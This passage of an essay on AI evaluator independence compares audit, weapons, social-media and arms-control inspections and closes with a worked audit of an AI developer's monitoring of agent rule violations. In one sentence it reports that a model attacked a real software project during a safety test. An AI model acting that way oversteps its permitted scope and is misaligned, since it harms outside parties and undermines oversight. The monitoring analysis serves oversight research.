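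The strongest argument for compulsion is that it can reach companies that would otherwise refuse to cooperate. Nearly everything known about good cooperation comes from a few developers that chose to give METR or Apollo access. Meta declined to sign the European code, and the Chinese developers that received the Commission's questions have no comparable record with outside evaluators. Compulsion can't crowd out goodwill in a company that has none, and the regulator would learn something even from that company's grudging answers.

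For companies that already cooperate, a law would help most by requiring things that don't depend on anyone's enthusiasm. A regulator can require a developer to keep its logs, supply an index of them, deliver the final model by a certain date and report how long the evaluators had it. The regulator can check each of these later without asking whether an engineer was forthcoming. But it can't order the engineer to mention a dataset that nobody thought to ask about, so evaluators would still need informal help, though they would lose less when it stopped.

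## What other inspection systems show

American inspectors spent more than a decade trying to see the files of audit firms in China that check the accounts of Chinese companies listed in the United States. At first the inspectors had only a cooperation agreement, but later they had a law that could force the companies off American stock exchanges. The audit firms' experience is close to that of an AI developer dealing with the same evaluator before and after a law with a serious penalty takes effect, which no developer has yet done.

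### Chinese audits before and after the penalty

Inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee auditors, review the working papers of finished audits and judge whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. In May 2013 the board signed a memorandum with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on exchanging audit documents for investigations. The memorandum did not cover routine inspections, which the two sides were still discussing. The PCAOB (2013) called it an important step, but later added a note to the announcement saying that China had not cooperated enough to give the board timely access to documents and testimony, even for investigations.

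The Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the papers before the Americans saw them, and would allow access only under an agreement. The board had faced similar legal requirements elsewhere and had reached workable agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities, according to its findings, quoted in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021). But with China, it either couldn't conclude an agreement or couldn't get the authorities to carry one out.

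In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to decide each year whether a foreign authority was preventing complete inspections. After three consecutive years of obstruction, the Securities and Exchange Commission would have to ban trading in the shares of companies that used the affected audit firms. The board made its first finding of obstruction a year later and counted 191 companies, worth about $1.9 trillion, that had recently used audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong (PCAOB, 2021).

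A new agreement, the Statement of Protocol, followed in August 2022. Under it, the board could choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview anyone involved in the audits. The board's chair, Erica Williams, said the agreement gave it complete access "on paper", according to *China-Based Companies* (2022). The parties did not publish the text, as the law firm Davis Polk noted, and they described it differently. The Americans emphasised direct access to audit staff, while the Chinese regulator emphasised that the papers would go through it and that its officials would take part in interviews, according to Mondaq's *U.S. And Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement On Access To Audit Materials*.

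The board then tested whether China would keep the agreement. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the board deliberately chose some audits of kinds that Chinese authorities had previously refused to show it, including those of large state-owned companies. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. It also set two deadlines for transferring documents, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end, to see whether the authorities would meet them. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, the board added another audit to its list. On 15 December it concluded that it had received everything it had asked for.

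The first results came out in May 2023. Williams (2023), in *PCAOB Releases 2022 Inspection Reports for Mainland China, Hong Kong Audit Firms*, reported serious deficiencies in all four audits inspected at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. In all seven, inspectors believed the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its work. The companies' accounts may still have been right, and eight audits chosen partly for their risk can't represent all Chinese audits. Williams added that first inspections in other countries had found similar problems. Still, investors had relied on these firms for years while no one could check their work.

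Williams (2022), in *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect, Investigate Chinese Firms*, thought that the access was possible only because of the law threatening a trading ban. As head of the agency, she had reason to praise the Congress that strengthened it, but the timing supports her claim. The board opened three investigations in March 2022, and the Chinese regulator began helping with its requests for documents in April, four months before the protocol. The threat of a ban was therefore already producing some cooperation when the only agreement in place was the one that had failed.

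The protocol was also much more detailed than the 2013 memorandum, and five state-owned companies had moved to leave American exchanges shortly before the two sides signed it, which may have reduced the number of secrets at stake for China. But the inspectors still examined audits of large state-owned companies, so those departures can't explain all of the change. The penalty probably accounts for most of it. The agreements with more than 20 other authorities suggest that a penalty matters mainly when the other side has a strong reason to refuse.

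The law's design probably mattered as much as the size of the penalty. The trading ban depended on a denial of access, so the board did not have to prove that the hidden papers contained anything bad. In the incentive condition, detection was close to certain, because an inspector notices when someone refuses to hand over a file. The ban would follow automatically after three years, which Congress later shortened to two. The European Commission, by contrast, would have to decide to withdraw an AI model and then defend that decision. The American law's effect seems to have lasted, since the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* page listed no findings of obstruction in effect in December 2025.

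An AI regulator could copy much of this. It could define complete access in advance, start by asking for whatever the developer refused last time, and publish its finding on access separately from its findings about the model. A private evaluator could do the same, but it could not bar a developer from a market for refusing access.

The comparison is weaker for the records themselves. Professional standards require auditors to write down what they checked and what they found, partly so that someone else can review it later. No comparable standard governs what AI developers must log, so an evaluator could have access to every file and still lack the evidence it needs. In China, the main obstacle was the government, and the firms could hand over their papers once it relented. At an AI developer, the people who hold the records are often the ones whose work the evaluator is judging.

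### Iraq: open doors and missing evidence

Few inspectors have had stronger rights than those the United Nations sent to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Security Council resolutions entitled them to go anywhere and see any record, immediately and without conditions. The Council had good reason to grant such broad powers, because Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite earlier inspections, which had concentrated on the facilities that a country declared, as Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

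Iraq obstructed the inspectors anyway. In September 1991 its forces surrounded a team in a Baghdad car park for four days after the team had found documents about the nuclear weapons programme. For years Iraq denied having made biological weapons. It began to admit this in July 1995 and disclosed much more after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected that August. His defection also led Iraq to hand over hundreds of thousands of pages that it had been hiding, although the inspectors had been entitled to them since 1991.

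The inspecting body, UNSCOM, also damaged its own position. Governments lent it many of its inspectors and continued to pay them. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and in January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The reports gave Iraq a credible argument for keeping inspectors out and made UNSCOM harder to defend, even for governments that wanted Iraq disarmed. The inspectors had left in December 1998, and UNSCOM never returned.

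Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors as international civil servants, who may not take instructions from any government. Hans Blix, who led it, told the Security Council that its staff served the United Nations and reported "to no one else". UNMOVIC still accepted tips from national intelligence agencies because it needed them to find undeclared sites. Employing inspectors this way made Iraq's accusation that they were asking intelligence questions much less plausible, though Iraq was still making it in January 2003.

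An AI evaluator could face similar problems if its staff were on leave from a rival developer, or if it passed what it learned to an intelligence agency. Even a developer with nothing to hide would then have a legitimate reason to refuse access. METR helps remove that reason by separating its Anthropic team from its other researchers.

UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in late November 2002. Two months later, Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, distinguished between cooperation on process and on substance. Process meant access and practical arrangements, such as opening buildings, providing offices and letting helicopters fly. Substance meant declaring all weapons programmes, then either presenting what remained for destruction or providing evidence that nothing remained. Blix thought Iraq was cooperating rather well on process but had not yet decided to do the same on substance.

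| What the inspectors wanted | What Iraq provided | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Access to more than 230 sites, promptly with one exception | Convincing evidence of what had happened to the old weapons |
| Documents | A declaration of some 12,000 pages, on time | Answers to the open questions, since most pages were reprints |
| Names of weapons staff | About 400, then some 80 more | Most of the more than 3,500 people UNSCOM had known about |
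| Private interviews | A promise to encourage them | Any interview without an official present, after 11 requests |

The interviews are the clearest warning for AI evaluators that a right to speak to people in private doesn't by itself make them feel safe doing so. The Security Council had explicitly given inspectors this right, and Iraq had agreed to encourage private interviews, but everyone the inspectors invited insisted on having an official present. Blix suggested that they might have wanted proof that they had said nothing unwelcome. An AI company's employees have far less to fear, but some may still prefer to have a manager in the room for much the same reason.

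Blix's team found gaps by comparing one set of records with another, much as METR did at OpenAI. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an air force document put the number at 13,000. The remaining 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq also resubmitted an old document without the table that recorded an import of about 650 kilograms of material for growing bacteria. Someone had renumbered the pages, so the omission looked deliberate.

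Inspectors could easily have inferred too much from these gaps. In February, Blix told the Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that the missing weapons existed (UN News, *No illicit weapons found so far*, 2003). The inspectors withdrew on 18 March, and the American-led invasion began the next day. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had destroyed most of its stockpiles in 1991 without inspectors present and had kept too little evidence to prove it.

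Poor cooperation on substance is therefore weak evidence that an organisation is hiding something terrible, but it's a good reason to withhold reassurance. A developer that deletes its logs could end up in Iraq's position, unable to show that its models behaved well even if they did. This is another reason to require developers to preserve records before anyone suspects a problem.

Most of the politics of the Iraq inspections does not carry over to AI evaluation. Iraq was a defeated dictatorship under crippling sanctions, and American officials had suggested that the sanctions would stay while Saddam Hussein remained in power, which made full disclosure much less attractive. The inspectors also had a list of banned items to look for, whereas an AI evaluator more often has to judge whether a model's abilities or a company's precautions are acceptable, which no amount of documentation can settle.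 Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had given up its nuclear weapons voluntarily and welcomed inspectors because it wanted to be believed. An AI developer can resemble either country, sometimes both in the same year, depending on whether it expects a favorable result.

### Facebook and "independence by permission"

Research on Facebook is closer to AI evaluation, because a private company controlled the data and could refuse to share it. In 2018 Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One to give academics access to Facebook's data. In 2020, after long delays that it attributed largely to privacy, Facebook released a large dataset about the links people shared and viewed.

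In September 2021 the *New York Times* reported that the dataset left out about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings Facebook could not infer from their activity. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the numbers did not match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error, which is believable, since a company trying to hide the gap would probably not have published the figures that exposed it. But academics had by then been working with the data for over a year. The omission mattered a great deal for research on politics because the users who remained were the more politically active half.

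In 2020, the company (now called Meta) began a second project with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose its other 15 members, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Their experiments included studying what happened when some users deactivated their accounts or saw posts in reverse chronological order. The first four papers appeared in July 2023.

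As an unusual safeguard, the Meta 2020 US election research partnership had Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observe the collaboration and report on it publicly. He attended about 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people and read emails and drafts. Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for others, because it had produced "independence by permission". He explained his reasoning in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023).

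Stroud and Tucker's team of academics controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. They took no money from Meta, although Meta paid for the research. But Meta could refuse anything that it thought endangered users' privacy or broke a legal obligation, and it would not let the academics invent new features to test. The team's financial independence also limited its access to data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle raw data. Because the team declined to do this, its members could not explore users' individual data themselves, but they could check the code and watch Meta's researchers work on a shared screen.

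Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one incident that fits this description, academics working on a paper asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics remarked that such data would have been useful, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have had some. Another paper in the same project was already using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was withholding or a misunderstanding. He saw Meta's researchers offer plenty of advice about methods, with possible signs of holding back only over access to data.

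Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the four experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. The academics agreed, with good reason, because the experiments were the quickest to analyse. Headlines then suggested that Facebook might not have harmed politics much. The same could happen at OpenAI, where METR is studying a training run before it assesses the company's monitoring. Even if METR is free to report what it finds, the public will probably hear about the training run first.

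Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". The academics' own view was closer to Wagner's. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that they thought the project had shown the huge value of access to such data but warned against using the same model again. They also objected when Meta wanted to publish its own interpretation of the findings before the papers appeared, and Meta waited. Wagner and *Science* both thought the statement Meta's Nick Clegg eventually made went further than the evidence supported.

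University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views* notes that Wagner found Meta had mostly kept its promises. The academics' independence was still limited, largely by what Meta had kept for itself and by what its staff did not think to mention or chose not to mention.

AI evaluators could adopt two of the project's safeguards fairly easily. The academics registered their study designs in advance, which made it harder for either side to change the question after seeing the results. And an observer like Wagner could describe an evaluator's access without having to defend the evaluation or negotiate for the next one. METR currently has to do all three jobs itself. The project's timetable would not suit AI evaluation, however, since the first papers took three years.

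### Who inspects under arms treaties

In April 2026, about 60 people spent two days searching a database of arms control agreements at the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, Sweden, for lessons for AI. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance, from treaties of 1959 to 2015, to learn which kind of inspector a future international treaty on AI should use.

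In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of the mechanisms. In agreements among more countries, international institutions did the inspecting in 47% of the mechanisms, probably because mutual inspections are hard to organise among a hundred countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral institution's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanently installed cameras, at eight to nine times the rate of countries inspecting each other.

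Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the same data in *Who Watches?* to examine challenge inspections, which usually follow a suspicion that someone has broken the rules. Institutions were responsible for nine of the 13 challenge inspection mechanisms, but only 21% of all mechanisms. At that overall rate, we would expect about three. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

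These figures describe what treaties allowed, so they can't show whether the inspected countries cooperated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that countries have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. Their proposed AI inspectorate would therefore respond automatically to unusual patterns in computing, without waiting for one government to accuse another. The American audit law suggests that automatic consequences can work, although someone would first have to decide which patterns count as unusual.

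Andersson Sundén and colleagues see three weaknesses in the analogy with chemical weapons inspections. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge how dangerous a capability is. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers, which would make it hard to recruit and keep good inspectors. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while inspection procedures for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997.

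Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with oversight of AI laboratories by individual governments, partly because two-party inspection has been so common. But in most of those treaties each side inspected the other, so a country that obstructed inspectors could expect its own to be obstructed. Laboratories don't inspect governments, which is another problem with applying the data to today's evaluators. The nearest equivalent in AI was a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Even reciprocal inspection doesn't always secure cooperation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and that the United States later revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The inspections did not resume after that.

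### Inspectors who stay

Some inspectors have lived beside the places they inspected. Thirty Americans watched every truck that left a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This worked partly because a missile is large and the inspectors knew what to look for. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic have a much less definite task, so resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants are probably a better comparison.

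The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at operating plants. Its rules require the owner to give them free office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way, so inspectors can see ordinary work as well as what managers have prepared for them. Anthropic's arrangement offers similar access, but a plant owner, unlike Anthropic, can't choose to end the inspections.

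Daily contact can also make inspectors too sympathetic to the people they inspect. The commission normally moves them to another site after seven years at most. Bank regulators, who also station examiners inside large banks, have had trouble with this. In 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published recordings that Carmen Segarra had secretly made while examining Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Segarra said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflicts of interest and then fired her when she refused. The New York Fed denied firing her for that reason. If Segarra was right, her own employer obstructed her, so the bank didn't need to. An embedded evaluator's staff may therefore need a way to record disagreements with their own managers as well as with the developer.

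## Impartial conduct, legitimacy and the settling of disputes

Goldman Sachs could not give orders to the New York Fed, so the Fed's examiners were formally independent of the bank. If Carmen Segarra's account is right, her superiors favoured the bank anyway. Independence is freedom from control by the organisation under examination or anyone else with a stake in the result. Impartiality is judging by the evidence and stated criteria, without favouring the developer, its rivals or its critics. An evaluator has legitimacy when developers, governments and the public accept its right to examine and judge. An access agreement can partly protect independence, but it can't make an evaluator impartial or make anyone accept its verdict.

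### Having one without the others

An evaluator can be impartial without being independent. In October 2025, when METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, Anthropic shared a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team (METR, 2025). That team may well have judged the report as strictly as any outsider would, but Anthropic pays its members and can reassign them.

Independence doesn't guarantee fairness either. A researcher with a private fortune may be free of any developer's influence but convinced that every large model is dangerous. That researcher could test a model 500 times and publish only the three worst answers.

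Legitimacy depends on what people believe about an evaluator, so it can be undeserved. People trusted FrontierMath as an independent test until they learned who had paid for it. An evaluator can also lose legitimacy even when its technical work is just as good as before, as the United Nations inspectors in Iraq did after reports of American eavesdropping.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that an independent evaluator must be free from orders, able to run and repeat its tests, and able to keep working over time. Among the twelve African evaluation projects it studied, those whose researchers designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access had at most partial independence. The paper counts free credits as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them, but it counts a grant as the evaluator's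 own while it lasts.

By that measure, METR's position is mixed. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, about 175 times the cost of the model use in the Hugging Face investigation. METR could therefore probably buy much of what it now gets free, except access to unreleased models.

### Why people accept decisions that go against them

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler's team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. People who had dealt with the police or courts in the meantime judged those authorities more by whether the procedure was fair than by whether they had got what they wanted. People who considered the authorities legitimate were also more likely to report obeying the law, even after Tyler controlled for how likely they thought they were to get caught.

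In Tyler's account, people consider a procedure fair if they can give their side, the decision-maker applies the rules consistently, officials treat them with respect, and the officials' motives seem sincere. An AI evaluator can do most of this with little effort by showing the developer a draft, using the same criteria for every company and explaining why it rejected a comment.

The experimental evidence is more mixed than the survey evidence. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found that students rated a decision as fairer if they could give their opinion, even after it had been made. The finding supports Tyler but is a little worrying, because an authority could gain acceptance by listening politely and changing nothing. In Queensland, Australia, police officers followed a respectful script at randomly chosen roadside breath tests, and drivers who heard it thought better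 of the encounter. When researchers tried something similar in Scotland, drivers' opinions of the police got slightly worse. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that perceptions of fair treatment are correlated with compliance, but that nobody had shown convincingly that fairer treatment causes people to comply.

It is unclear how far any of this extends to companies, though some evidence suggests that it does. Lind and colleagues studied court-ordered arbitration in the United States, where either side could reject the result and go to trial. Both companies and individuals were more likely to accept a result if they thought the process had been fair. In Australia, John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that nursing homes complied better after inspections in which inspectors treated managers as trustworthy.

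A nursing home manager both meets the inspector and runs the home, but at a large AI developer, the engineer whom evaluators treat fairly rarely decides whether to delay a launch. The person who does decide answers to shareholders. Fair treatment therefore probably does more for everyday cooperation, such as prompt and full answers from engineers, than for decisions worth billions of dollars.

An evaluator also needs legitimacy with several groups that want different things. A developer will find the process fairer if the evaluator takes its comments seriously, but a sceptical reader may see each change made in response as a favour to the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on conclusions. An evaluator could publish a list of the changes it made after the developer's comments, so that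 readers could check whether each one corrected a factual error.

### The Forum's letter

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of organisations that test AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND among the Forum's eight founding members. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman promised to embed evaluators, the Forum published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed it, but so did many people who run evaluation organisations and would benefit if developers accepted the conditions.

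To limit conflicts of interest, the signatories want evaluators that leading developers do not own or govern. An embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with them, accept no payment that depends on its findings, and disclose and try to reduce any remaining conflicts. "Significant" is not defined, so a company could argue that a contract worth millions is insignificant to a firm with revenue in the billions.

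The signatories also want evaluators to have full editorial control. Developers could request redactions only through a "time-limited" process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. "Time-limited" might mean that the developer has a fixed number of days to request cuts, or that the cuts eventually expire. Expiring cuts would be much better for the public, since a secret about training methods may be worth little in two years.

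Evaluators should also be safe from retaliation if they choose reasonable methods and reach unflattering conclusions. The letter's two examples of protection are limits on retaliatory lawsuits and funding that an evaluator can count on after a harsh report. Neither would stop a developer from not inviting the evaluator back, which costs less than a lawsuit and is harder to prove. An access agreement could reduce this risk by running for, say, two years and letting the developer end it early only for listed reasons, such as a leak.

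### The AEF-1 standard

The Forum's AEF-1 standard predates the letter and applies to individual evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio among the standard's authors, so the evaluators largely wrote the standard they use to report on themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions.

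AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for access, computing power, time and freedom of analysis. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators complete a checklist on these conditions and publish it with their findings.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes one such disclosure. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, then received only four days. It reported that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Without the checklist, hardly anyone would have known about these shortfalls, but the standard did not get SecureBio any more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining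 power" and that changing this would take a law.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's members are not independent in any sense the public should accept. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving".

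METR refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but it lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of funding. That fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic, and a reassuring METR report could in principle raise the value of such a stake. Tallinn has also publicly called for a pause in AI development, so it's hard to say which way a donor like him would push, if at all. Having many donors makes METR less dependent on any one of them, but not on the small social circle that several of them share.

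People involved in the Forum replied to Bak-Coleman by pointing to AEF-1. This led to a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), about gaps in the standard. The most serious gap concerns employment. The checklist's question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, so someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

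Bak-Coleman found that one member of METR's team for the November study of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He also found that a researcher credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention this departure. AEF-1 also does not expressly bar control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

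In its defence, METR seems to have disclosed the job talks itself, since Bak-Coleman's link about them goes to METR's own disclosures. According to NPR, METR has also reported that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, so a strict ban on past ties could leave some evaluations without anyone competent to do them.

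But a shortage of experts doesn't explain why the checklist omits recent jobs and pending offers, since disclosing them wouldn't exclude anyone. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the Forum and is AEF-1's lead author, co-authored that proposal. A person in job talks with a developer could at least leave the team assessing that developer, and METR could still use their skills elsewhere.

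Evaluators' hope of future access is much harder to deal with. Adan and colleagues describe this pressure as structural capture, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address it. Disclosure, such as METR's admissions about its need for good relationships, helps readers adjust for the pressure but does not reduce it. Reducing it would require changing who decides which evaluator gets access.

Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations that AEF-1 covers "clearly captured", which is stronger than the evidence supports. METR published criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports in May and November, which a captured evaluator would hardly have done. Still, we can't see the criticisms that an evaluator decided not to write, and Bak-Coleman is right that legitimacy depends on how the arrangement looks from outside. METR's conflict policy similarly requires staff to imagine publishing full details of a conflict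 and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. However, METR applies this test to itself, and someone outside the organization would be better placed to answer that question.

### The dispute over Accenture

Accenture has much more direct ties to a developer. In mid-September Anthropic named it as the company's first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Another part of Anthropic was already working with Accenture to persuade businesses to adopt its AI tools. Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

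The companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict. When NPR asked about it, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture referred the reporters to the press releases. The Forum's letter, which includes a rule against other significant business, came out days after the announcement.

There are arguments for using a firm like Accenture. It has far more staff than any nonprofit evaluator, and it could survive losing Anthropic as a client. It could also separate Faculty's evaluators from the consultants who sell Claude, and pay the evaluators without regard to those sales. But neither measure would remove its senior managers' interest in the joint business.

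Accounting has had the same problem. In 2000 the audit firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Nobody has shown that Accenture has softened anything for Anthropic. Congress's ban applies without such proof, because investors can't tell from a clean audit report whether consulting fees influenced it.

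### Why developers need to trust evaluators too

A developer that opens its systems to an evaluator takes a risk, even if the evaluator means well. In March 2026, thieves stole METR's key and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000, as METR disclosed on 31 August. The key was on a researcher's personal server, where an app written largely by AI had a flaw that switched off its login check. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use enormous amounts of computing. It also wasn't paying for the credits, so no bill or budget limit stopped the spending.

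The May incident is more worrying for developers. METR had accidentally put some sensitive data from AI models into a database that outsiders could reach by exploiting a bug. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. Attackers had also probed that part of the system. METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything private, but developers could reasonably attribute that to luck.

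METR's response was fairly reassuring. It told the developer whose credits were stolen, hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal ones and published an account of its mistakes. It showed the account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes. METR has SOC 2 Type I security certification, which covers the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time. A developer could ask for Type II, where an auditor tests over several months whether the controls work.

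Evaluators also have to keep the models they test from harming others. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which reported that no harm resulted.

After incidents like these, a developer has a fair reason to ask for better security before it shares more. It should be able to name the weakness and accept a fix. If an evaluator has fixed the weakness and passed an outside test, and the developer still cites that weakness to refuse access, it is probably now using security as an excuse.

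### A dispute, one step at a time

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring system flagged at least 95% of the serious rule violations by AI agents inside the company from January to June. An auditor is checking the claim, and the developer won't hand over the logs from its research cluster, where agents did 60% of their work.

The auditor should begin with a specific request, such as "the log of every agent that ran on the research cluster between 1 January and 30 June, by Friday", rather than "all relevant logs". The company can only grant, refuse or delay a request like that. Saying how much data is missing also helps. METR got far more data from OpenAI after it had measured how much was missing.

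If the developer refuses, the auditor should ask for a written explanation. The developer should name the category of secret, the harm it expects and the person who made the decision, and state whether its own risk team has the logs. Many disputes probably end at this stage, because the person who refused may not have known that the agreement covered the material.

Suppose the developer replies that the logs reveal its training methods. The auditor could then suggest a narrower substitute, such as reading 300 randomly chosen tasks on the developer's premises and taking no copies. If the auditor finds no unflagged violation among them, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cluster's tasks contain one. In a cluster of 60,000 tasks, that could still leave almost 600 with missed violations. Because a small sample suits common problems better than rare ones, the auditor would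 do better here to write a search for suspicious actions and watch one of the developer's employees run it on all the logs.

If no substitute is adequate, the auditor has to state the limitation in its report, beside the conclusion it affects. Readers need to know that the auditor asked for the cluster's logs, that the developer refused, and that the overall rate could be much lower than the company claims. They can't learn this from a general statement such as "We had limited access."

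A public challenge goes further, because the auditor says that the refusal was unjustified. Anthropic's terms let METR do this for redactions. The auditor should give the developer a few days' notice and publish the developer's reply in full, partly out of fairness and partly because the reply may contain a good reason that nobody had mentioned. People will take public challenges less seriously if an auditor makes one over every small disagreement.

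### When an auditor gives no opinion

Financial auditors have long had rules for missing evidence. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705 covers cases where an auditor can't simply approve a company's accounts. The auditor's choice of opinion depends on whether the problem is material, meaning that it could change readers' decisions, and whether it is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it extends beyond specific parts of the accounts, affects a substantial proportion of them, or is fundamental to understanding them.

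| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has the evidence, and the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" the problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them. In a disclaimer, the auditor explains that it could not get enough evidence to give any opinion.

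The same rule applies to the monitoring claim. Suppose first that the developer withholds only the logs of an office tool where agents did 4% of their work. In the other logs, the auditor finds 200 serious violations, of which the system flagged 196, or 98%. If violations were equally common in the office tool, there would be about eight more. If the system missed all eight, it would have flagged 196 of 208, or 94%, just below the claimed 95%. The missing logs are therefore material, but they affect only one small part of the company, so the auditor should give a qualified opinion.

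In the research cluster example, the auditor can see only the 40% of the work done outside the cluster. It finds 80 violations there, of which the system flagged 79. At the same rate, there would be about 120 more in the cluster. The system's overall detection rate could then be anywhere from about 40% (79 of 200), if it missed all of those, to over 99%, if it caught them all. The auditor should disclaim an opinion because the evidence is compatible with both an excellent system and a terrible one.

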